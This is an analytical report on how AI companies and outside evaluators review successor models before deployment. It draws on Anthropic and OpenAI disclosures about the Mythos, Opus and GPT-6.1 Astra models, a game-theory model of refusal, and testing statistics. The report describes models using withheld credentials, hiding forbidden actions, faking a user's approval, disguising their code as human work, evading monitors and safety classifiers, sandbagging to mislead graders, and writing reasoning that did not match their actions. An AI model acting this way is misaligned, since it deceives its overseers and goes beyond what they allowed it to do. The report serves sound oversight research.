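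None of the three company frameworks gives a veto to research leads or to the safety staff who examine the model. Both can object, and research leads can decline to use a model, but senior executives decide. Outside reviewers have had even less power.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, published in May, is the clearest example. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of the automated tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

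METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the survey could not support the conclusion. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

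Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant. METR thought this follow-up could push people towards less alarming answers, although it saw no sign of strong pressure. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that progress could accelerate dangerously without AI replacing the researchers, if AI carried out all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research.

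METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Reviewers at a gate before internal deployment could not have had that record of public use, only the evidence that METR found inadequate.

METR's review had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. But it could not have stopped the release of Opus 4.6, which customers were already using when the review began on 6 March, and it did not cover the more capable Mythos Preview. The pilot's terms gave Anthropic a veto over publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing from the text.

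### What embedded evaluators may see

Anthropic gave up that veto for METR in October 2026. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

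METR may also tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR's access as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised to bring in evaluators in a similar way.

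Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its deployment and speak directly to staff. They could therefore learn of a successor before it is deployed internally, which an outside reviewer of a finished report usually cannot. Anthropic describes powers to observe, verify and report, but it does not give evaluators the power to block a model, and it maintains that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

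Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but the comparison overstates the evaluators' power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts. A published finding could still have legal consequences. For example, if it showed that a company had broken its own safety framework, California's attorney general would have a reason to investigate.

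The evaluators' independence is also unsettled. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars them from holding equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic and one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

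### Why refusal is expensive when rivals continue

An executive who can refuse a successor model has to consider what competitors will do. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) models the choice as a game in which two players, who may be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player gains a benefit of 1 by starting and nothing otherwise. Each process that is started does expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally.

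Much depends on whether the danger doubles when both players start. Conitzer considers two extremes. In one, the risks add up, so two processes do damage of 2*r*. In the other, self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, so a second process adds no danger. The table gives one player's payoff in an example of each.

| This player | Rival | Risks add up, *r* = 3/4 | Risks overlap completely, *r* = 3/2 |
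|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Starts | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Starts | Refrains | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Refrains | Starts | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Refrains | Refrains | 0 | 0 |

When the risks add together, each player does better by starting, whatever the rival does. Both therefore start and get −1/2, although both would have preferred 0. This Prisoner's Dilemma arises only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Below that range, both players gain when both start. Above it, starting does a player more harm than good, so even a selfish player would refrain.

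When the risks overlap completely, refraining is best if the rival refrains too. But if the rival starts, refraining gives up the benefit without preventing any damage. It is therefore stable for both to refrain or for both to start, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived alone, but each may do so once the other has, because one flame is enough to burn the house down.

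He thinks reality lies between the extremes. Let *s* be the share of its own risk that a player adds when the rival has already started, so *s* is 1 if the risks add up and 0 if they overlap completely. A player that refrains gives up the benefit of 1 and avoids damage of *sr*, so refraining is better for that player only if *sr* is greater than 1. If *r* is 3/2 and *s* is 1/2, *sr* is 0.75, so a player who cares only about its own payoff would follow the rival, even though both would end up at −1.25.

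Anthropic gave much the same reasoning for ending its unconditional pledge. Its two remaining promises to delay apply when rivals are far behind or have strong safeguards, which are cases where refusing a model would not leave a careless competitor ahead.

Common rules can remove the penalty for refusing, but what they must include depends on the game. In the Stag Hunt, each player wants to refrain if it is sure the other will, so credible inspection may be enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would still gain by cheating, so the rules must also impose a sanction larger than that gain, which is 1/4 when *r* is 3/4. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

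Conitzer also thinks coordination should be possible. He suspects that companies expect each other to press on mainly because they always have, and that the conditions that made this expectation harmless no longer hold. A clearly defined red line would help because crossing it would be a decision each side could see the other make, rather than a gradual drift.

Refusing alone may be less of a disadvantage than Conitzer's game implies. Amodei argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose it for that reason and tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. A visible refusal might similarly make a rival's refusal more likely. Conitzer's game leaves this out because both players choose once and at the same time. However, Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and a company gives up less by copying a safety practice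 than by forgoing a successor model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November. The pause will test whether competitors follow an example that requires a larger sacrifice.

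## What happened when AI companies used such gates?

In February 2026, Anthropic kept the first usable version of Claude Mythos Preview from most of its staff for 24 hours while a team looked for signs that it was misaligned. This was Anthropic's first such review. The team found no reason to stop, and the company approved the model. By early April, monitoring of the model in use had revealed behaviour more worrying than anything the team had found.

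Anthropic was candid about what went wrong in this episode in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a document in which a developer publishes its test results. Readers can therefore compare an approval with what happened afterwards, which is rarely possible.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic previously let staff use a model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Even an early snapshot could then work as an agent inside coding tools such as Claude Code. Anthropic became more cautious with Mythos Preview because the model was improving so much during training. The company worried that a misaligned model with such abilities could act against it from inside its own systems.

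During the 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of the tools in which it could act as an agent. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. (Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network.)

Several of these assessments examined the model's behaviour. In an automated behavioural audit, another AI model put it through invented scenarios and looked for misconduct. The team also ran a version of the audit in which it altered the model's internal activity to suppress evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it may be under test. The team gave the model a week's worth of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents and monitored the results. It also reviewed the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning. Security specialists tried to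 get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

Other assessments measured what the model could hide. The team tested how well it could evade safeguards and checked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The team also measured how well the model could reason in a single pass through the network, without writing anything down. A model that does this well could make plans that never appear in the written reasoning that people and monitoring systems check.

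The team found no evidence that the model had coherent misaligned goals, meaning stable aims of its own that it pursued across situations. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one test, it told the user about malicious instructions it had received instead of following them.

The model also showed warning signs. It was clearly better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and much better at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. It sometimes misrepresented its work by inventing steps and inputs or by submitting proofs it knew to be wrong. Anthropic thought that the model's competence made these fabrications harder to spot, but that they were still detectable.

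The team combined its findings into one recommendation to go ahead. Research leadership reviewed it and lifted the block, and the model became available for internal use on 24 February. Anthropic's account of the review doesn't name these leaders or specify what result would have made them refuse. Without a failing score set in advance, outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

### What the review missed

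Anthropic writes that the review missed the most concerning behaviour it later saw, which emerged only through monitored internal use. The company observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. Some versions used credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. One posted internal technical material on a public site against the user's wishes. Another, asked to stop one evaluation, shut down similar ones that other people were running, despite a warning to be careful. In a few cases, a version took a step it seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts.

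Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were trying to finish tasks users had set, but in ways the users would not have wanted. It found no sign of a hidden goal, so the review's answer about coherent goals still looks correct. But a model can also be misaligned in how it pursues a goal, and the review was much less able to detect recklessness.

A better review might not have led to a refusal. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them, but it considers the risk manageable in hindsight and the model very valuable. If research leadership had known about the incidents in advance, it might have approved the model with fewer permissions. The review's main failure was that the people approving the model lacked information that could have changed the terms of their approval.

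Anthropic gives several reasons for this failure. It was most worried about long agentic sessions, but its automated auditor cannot easily simulate very long sessions convincingly. The worst behaviour was also rare, so testers would have needed many sessions to see it. The 24-hour limit encouraged them to focus on blatant failures. In a later retrospective, the company concluded that it should also have rehearsed the tests on an even earlier snapshot to fix any problems beforehand.

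Keeping the testing group small limited the damage the model could do, but it also meant that testers saw the model do fewer kinds of work than the whole company would later give it. A longer test would not have solved this problem. Anthropic could have made the test more realistic by adding people and tasks, but at some point that would have amounted to deploying the model.

The model's good behaviour in tests was misleading too. In every assessment of how the models chose to act, all versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Because Mythos Preview was reliable, staff used it more broadly, often giving it more access and interacting with it less frequently. The company compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients trust the guide on harder climbs. Reviewers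 who examine a snapshot before anyone has used it cannot see how much people will later trust it.

Anthropic had a partial warning from training, where the model had shown loosely similar behaviour. Staff were concerned but could not tell how this behaviour would carry over into real use.

Anthropic still thinks the review was worth doing and has promised to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the real tools. This seems reasonable, since the review took only a day and had a fair chance of catching a model that would readily help to steal its own weights. But Anthropic calls the review a coarse check, so passing it is weak evidence that a model is safe to leave unsupervised.

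Monitored use then revealed some problems that the review could not. Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response. It observed no equally severe misbehaviour in the final version, although that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

By April, the model was doing work important to its successors. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the model was widely used in research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without frequent human involvement. It had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried the company, including poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but it had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and it wrote that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

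### What changed with later Claude models

Anthropic apparently repeated the February exercise, since its August risk report also covers such reviews. The company has also made its behavioural tests more realistic. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, describes an audit of about 2,900 sessions. In some, the model had real tools on isolated computers, with copies of Anthropic's code and records of actual internal work.

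Some test scenarios continued real sessions in which a model had behaved recklessly. In another 86, the model took over a real session that offered a particularly good opportunity to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. These tests address the complaint that the February scenarios were too artificial, and Anthropic reports that the model seems to have trouble distinguishing them from real use. They are less useful for assessing kinds of work that staff have not yet tried to give a model.

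Monitoring of internal use continued to find problems relevant to human approval. Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview, in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions. In one case, it invented a user message confirming a change to an experiment, then made the change. In another, an agent treated an instruction from a supervising agent as permission to edit a running job, although both had acknowledged that a person had told them not to. Anthropic also reports that the model tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review.

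These cases are rare, but they matter for any company that lets a model work between formal gates. A record of human approval is poor evidence if the model can write the record, so the company has to collect approvals through a channel the model cannot imitate or alter.

The next release, Claude Opus 5, did not obviously reduce the problem. In its *System Card* (2026), published in July, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. But monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions at a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5.

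Mythos Preview acted as the judge in the June audit, scoring the behaviour of its successor, Mythos 5. Its scores helped shape how the people assessing Mythos 5 saw the new model. This was within four months of Mythos Preview's own one-day review in February, which had covered an earlier version. If that review had let through a model inclined to excuse certain faults, the June audit could have been less likely to find them.

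In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured and that the models had broken into real organisations. Delaying deployment does not prevent this kind of accident, because the model does the damage during testing.

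Anthropic has since introduced more thorough monitoring and made its training and testing environments more secure. It also requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, which amounts to a small gate before testing.

Monitoring after deployment has also had gaps. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an incident from the August report in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. A company that relies on monitoring to find what its reviewers missed could learn of misconduct that occurs during such a gap very late, or never.

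### Refusing after deployment

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its staff had already been using a model built for long tasks when incidents led the company to withdraw it from internal use. The company later restored the model with monitoring.

Refusing sign-off late can prevent further harm, but it does not undo the work the model has already done. Staff can find and replace the model's contributions to the next model only if they have kept good records. A company that expects to withdraw some models should therefore record its models' contributions from the first day of internal use.

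Restoring a model also differs from approving it the first time, because the company now knows that the model can cause incidents and is relying on someone to notice the next one in time. Returning the model to staff with monitoring is more reasonable than returning it without, but the value of monitoring depends on how quickly people respond to alerts.

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That was probably fast enough for a conversation with a chatbot, but it might not be if an agent were copying files or altering training data.

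OpenAI then stopped training its most powerful models, evaluating them, and running them with tools until it had further precautions in place. This went much further than blocking a release, because it also halted the models' development and restricted their use inside the company. But OpenAI was responding to an incident, and the agent had already reached the internet.

### Refusing only the release

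OpenAI disclosed the September incident on the 25th. Three days later, news broke that it had shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that also attributes the decision to safety standards.

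The decision is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a major product. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that the news came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model. This timing counts against the view that competition always overrides safety concerns.

However, the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI was under scrutiny for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a US Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. If the court agreed, it would create the external approval requirement that the main state laws on frontier AI lack. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it had less to lose by holding back an upgrade.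 The case does not show what the company would do if it had no recent model on the market and faced no scrutiny.

The fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra resembles a quality that researchers want. Jain said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. Mint describes a choice between making a model more persistent and ensuring it does nothing unsafe or unauthorised. Anthropic had seen a similar tension in the final version of Mythos Preview, where the clearest theme in staff feedback was that the model kept trying when it should have waited for a person.

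Persistence makes a model more useful for research that runs for hours or days, so a research team may be tempted to accept a model that the company would not give to customers. According to Rai, Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The bar could therefore be lower for models used inside the company, where they can influence their successors.

OpenAI plans to keep the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for more reinforcement learning and use it in future GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable. This is a sensible way to save an expensive model if the faults arose in the last stage of training, because the company could go back to an earlier snapshot and train it differently. If the faults began earlier, or if training continues from the rejected snapshot, the next model could inherit them. More training might also leave the underlying disposition in place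 while teaching the next model to pass the tests that Astra failed.

A refusal meant to protect the next generation therefore has to cover more than the release. It should specify which snapshots the company may continue to train and whether the rejected model may write training code or produce data for its replacement.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview had the same limitation. In April, the company decided against general release, mainly because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work and continued to use it widely inside the company. The decision gave customers some protection but did not stop the model from helping to build later models.

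A release gate does not cover models that the company does not plan to release. One such model, Anthropic's Model 2, was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to thezvi. Anthropic's November pause also covers only general release. If staff keep using unreleased models during the pause, the models helping to build the next generation will move further ahead of those that outsiders can test.

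## What can reviewers learn by testing the finished successor?

One clear case of sabotage or deceit during testing is enough to justify refusing a finished successor. Approval rests on a weaker inference, because reviewers have to conclude from a limited number of mostly artificial situations that the successor will behave acceptably through months of real work. Most of the public detail about such tests comes from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so the evidence below is largely self-reported.

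### Behavioural audits and expert reading

The automated behavioural audit covers the widest range of situations. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic started from about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. An investigator model acted out each scenario with the model under test. It wrote the instructions, played the user and often invented the results of the tools the model tried to use. It could also rewind a conversation and try something else, or insert misconduct into the model's earlier replies to see whether it would continue. A judge model then scored the behaviour on several dozen measures, such as willingness to help with fraud and failure to mention important facts. Two different investigators each worked through the full list, for about 2,300 sessions per model tested.

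Because every model faces the same scenarios, an audit is a good way to tell whether a successor behaves better than its predecessor. But Anthropic based some of the scenarios on real sessions in which earlier models had been reckless, and it points out that a new model that is equally reckless in different situations would look safer than it is.

The judge model can be wrong too, particularly if it favours models from its own family. Anthropic checked for this by asking models to score transcripts that they were told came from Claude or from a rival model. An earlier version of Mythos Preview scored the supposed Claude transcripts less than 0.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is reassuring about favouritism, but a judge may still share the successor's blind spots and pass conduct that a person would reject.

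Human experts can notice problems that no scoring category covers. Anthropic's staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts of Mythos Preview, choosing some at random or by text search so that they did not depend on the automated judge. Anthropic reports in its risk update that they found few important cases that the automated scoring had missed. But the tests produced tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so staff could read only a small fraction of them.

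Experts also rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. To check whether the wording of Mythos Preview's reasoning contained hidden information, Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase. The two did about equally well at mathematics, so the original wording probably contained no useful hidden code.

Mythos Preview could leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning. Outside testers gave it unfinished research sessions in which an AI assistant had already begun to undermine safety research. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its written reasoning didn't match its actions in 65% of those cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The test was artificial, because a model would normally have to begin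 the sabotage itself, but it shows that written reasoning can mislead a careful reader.

### Capability tests and deliberate underperformance

A capability test measures what a successor can do, such as carry out research or break into a computer network. Passing is strong evidence that the successor has the ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have allowed too little time or provided poor tools. When outside testers tried Mythos Preview on simulated networks, its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the testers treated their results as a lower bound.

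Reviewers also have to decide what score would be too high. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace its research staff. After the next major release, thezvi complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good but disputes the one on automated research, citing METR's study of Anthropic.

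Capability tests can also make a clean audit more convincing, because a misaligned successor that cannot keep a secret will probably be caught. Anthropic tested this ability in Mythos Preview by telling it to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. With long written reasoning, it completed both tasks undetected about 4–5% of the time, more often than any earlier Claude model. In a separate test, none of the models could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation.

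Based on such results, Anthropic was moderately confident that Mythos Preview could not have hidden a coherent misaligned goal from the assessment. The argument works well for a model that is bad at concealment, but it weakens as models get better at it. It also assumes that the model performed as well as it could on these tests, and a model with the goal of appearing harmless would have a reason to fail them.

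Such sandbagging is hard to detect. Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher read the 20 it flagged. In four cases, Mythos Preview scored low because it had found a way to cheat and declined to use it. In another, it had found the answers to a prediction task and could have submitted almost perfect predictions. It reasoned that these would look suspicious and submitted less accurate ones, which still depended on cheating. It seems to have been hiding the cheating rather than its ability, but it did lower its score to influence a reviewer. Anthropic caught this because the model had written down its reasoning.

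*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder trial. One team prepared ten models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Several techniques looked promising after the game, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming. Only one team examined the ten models, so the experiment cannot provide a general detection rate. Automated auditors had severe limitations, and people were still better at the task.

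### Replaying real work

Reviewers can also give the successor requests that staff previously sent to another model. Real requests are less likely to look like tests, and they resemble at least some of the work the successor will do.

Anthropic used a version of this method to study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. It took real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview had done something destructive, cut each session off just before that action, and let both models choose the next step. Mythos Preview chose a destructive step less often, although the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used. Both models acted destructively less than half the time, so a successor that behaves well in a single replay may just have been lucky. Reviewers should therefore run each replay many times.

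Old sessions do not include the longer tasks and wider access that staff tend to give a more capable successor. A successor tested on these sessions also has to continue from its predecessor's steps, which it might never have taken itself.

Anthropic puts more weight on monitored use by its own staff. Real use contains no invented scenario for the model to recognize as a test, although staff seldom create the extreme situations that an audit can. Reviewers at a gate before internal deployment must decide without evidence from staff use.

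### Reading the model's activations

Interpretability tools work on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. One tool separates these numbers into "features", patterns that often correspond to a concept such as bypassing security. Another, an activation verbalizer, is a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. Researchers can also "steer" a model by adding or subtracting a pattern as it runs, to see whether its behaviour changes.

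These methods can reveal things the model never writes. In one training task, Mythos Preview used macros after being told not to, then added a line to its script that did nothing except declare that it had used none. The model's visible reasoning did not mention a grader, but the verbalizer described the line as a trick to mislead one. Anthropic also found signs that the later Mythos 5 recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressions while taking them.

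Reviewers should not take such readings as a transcript of the model's thoughts. Anthropic warns that a verbalizer can invent details, and different tools may support different interpretations. When a safety filter blocked an early Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission into a script, the model planned a way around the block. Features related to evasion and secrecy became active, but the verbalizer's description suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. The readings did not settle whether this was deceit or a misunderstanding.

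The absence of a suspicious feature is also weak evidence that a model is behaving well. In another case, the verbalizer found repeated signs that Mythos Preview was thinking about a grader, while the feature method found none. Anthropic suspected that its feature method had not learned that concept. Steering gives better evidence of what causes a behaviour, but its results can also be complicated. Steering with patterns associated with transgression made misconduct more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, perhaps because the patterns sometimes led the model to reconsider.

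### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can undermine any behavioural test. A model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in deployment, and its output may give no sign that it detected the test.

Anthropic found evidence of unstated test awareness in about 29% of Mythos Preview's transcripts from the main behavioural suite. Its researchers first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing. They then applied the verbalizer to the activations at the start of each reply, which often contain information about what the model is about to write. A grader checked the resulting descriptions for signs of test awareness, such as a mention of a simulated safety evaluation.

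The rate of awareness depends on what is counted. About 7.6% of individual replies showed awareness, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Of the separate conversations, 71.3% showed no unspoken awareness, and the remaining 28.7% is apparently the source of the 29% figure. Most full sessions, which can each contain dozens of conversations, showed some awareness, partly because of discussions late in a session that were openly about testing.

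As a control, the researchers applied the verbalizer to 465 real coding sessions. Only seven of about 2,700 replies, or 0.3%, showed unspoken awareness, so the method does not find it everywhere. But the real sessions were mostly less dramatic than the audit, and a second measure of awareness agreed only weakly with the first. The 29% is best read as a rough sign that the model often noticed it was being tested.

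Noticing a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that made the model most suspicious and the others. To test the effect directly, researchers compared an early version's activations on paired prompts, such as one in which an agent realises it is being tested and one in which it does not. They subtracted the difference from the model's activations during the audit. As a control, they repeated the procedure with patterns from unrelated sentences, such as ones about trains arriving and leaving.

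With its test awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved moderately more. Its willingness to help people with misuse increased the most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The altered model still misbehaved less than an unaltered Opus 4.6.

The increase has two plausible explanations, which thezvi described in *Claude Opus 4.6* after Anthropic found a similar effect in that model. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, in which case ordinary tests understate the risk of misuse. Or it may treat an artificial-looking request as a sign of misuse, in which case its suspicion would also protect real users, and suppressing that suspicion would make the model look worse than it is.

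Suppression is useful, but reviewers cannot rely on it to expose a model that behaves well only when tested. Anthropic had no direct evidence that it would do so, and had not applied it to the most realistic audits, in which the model used real tools. Reviewers would also have to measure its effect again for each successor, because its effect on one model is a poor predictor of its effect on the next.

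The newest figures are higher, but they come from a different method and are not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic now has an investigator with interpretability tools examine each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts reaching that score was, in order of model release, 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

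Cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how awareness of being tested changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, or even in which direction. Awareness may lead a model to act more carefully in order to pass, which makes the test too lenient, or to take risks it would otherwise avoid if nothing real seems to be at stake, which makes the test too harsh. A reviewer who knows only that awareness influenced 43% of transcripts cannot correct for either effect.

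Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. In addition to its own tests, the company relies on training records, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and interpretability.

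Outside testers also have trouble assessing a model that can tell it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Those who examined Mythos Preview reported that it never sabotaged safety research unprompted, but they advised caution because the model could distinguish their tests from real sessions with 78% accuracy when asked. At a gate, reviewers should treat a declined assessment as missing evidence, and not approve the successor merely because nobody reported a fault.

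### How many tests a rare fault needs

A successor can also pass because its misconduct is too rare to appear during testing. Suppose it misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance that all *n* trials go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 95% gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, this is about 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Reviewers therefore need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 trials.

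The same calculation limits what reviewers can conclude from a clean result. If *n* trials produce no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing none.

Anthropic's measured rates for Mythos Preview, mostly from earlier versions, give an idea of the scale. The second to fourth rates in the table are upper limits, so those behaviours may be rarer and even harder to find. The original rates refer to different units, such as training episodes and individual outputs, but the table treats each unit as one trial.

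| Behaviour | Rate used | Chance of appearing in 2,300 trials | Trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round network limits in training | 1 in 2,000 | 68% | 6,000 |
| Trying to get round restrictions in internal use | 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 30,000 |
| Clear dishonesty in internal use | 1 in 500,000 | 0.5% | 1.5 million |
| Clear cover-up in a coding session | 1 in 1 million | 0.2% | 3 million |

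If an audit of 2,300 sessions finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.13%. If staff then ran a million sessions with the successor, about 1,300 could go wrong without contradicting the audit.

Even this bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. If a successor misbehaves only when it detects that it is not being tested, its misbehavior rate under test is zero, and 30 million clean trials would reveal nothing about its rate in real use. Hour-long tests would likewise miss a fault that appears only after days of continuous work.

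The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs of one scenario are not fully independent. Anthropic's 2,300 sessions came from half as many scenarios, so they probably amount to fewer than 2,300 independent trials. Finally, the judge must detect misconduct. If it detects only a share *d* of cases, the upper bound becomes 3/(*dn*), so missing half the cases doubles the number of trials needed for the same bound.

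Reviewers need fewer trials if they focus on situations likely to provoke the fault. Suppose a successor misbehaves in 1% of sessions where it lacks a permission it needs, and such sessions make up 1% of its work. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000. Reviewers would need about 300 trials to find the fault if they tested only sessions with a missing permission, instead of 30,000 across all sessions, but they would have to guess the trigger in advance.

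Rates from tests designed to provoke misbehavior do not carry over to ordinary use. In November, Anthropic published a test called Siren, in which models worked in deliberately weakened sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused forbidden resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%. In a similar test described by Help Net Security, the rates were 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The absolute rates depend on the scenarios, but in both tests they fell sharply from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. Some of that drop could come from the newer model's greater suspicion of tests.

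A misaligned model might choose to misbehave so rarely that the misconduct would appear in a large deployment but not in a small test. Anthropic tested this ability by asking models to take a harmless action 1% of the time over 4,000 trials, which should have produced about 40 cases. Mythos Preview never took the action when it had no obvious source of randomness or suggested method, and took it 18 times when a method was suggested. It seems poor at this strategy and no better than its predecessors.

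### Searching for planted faults

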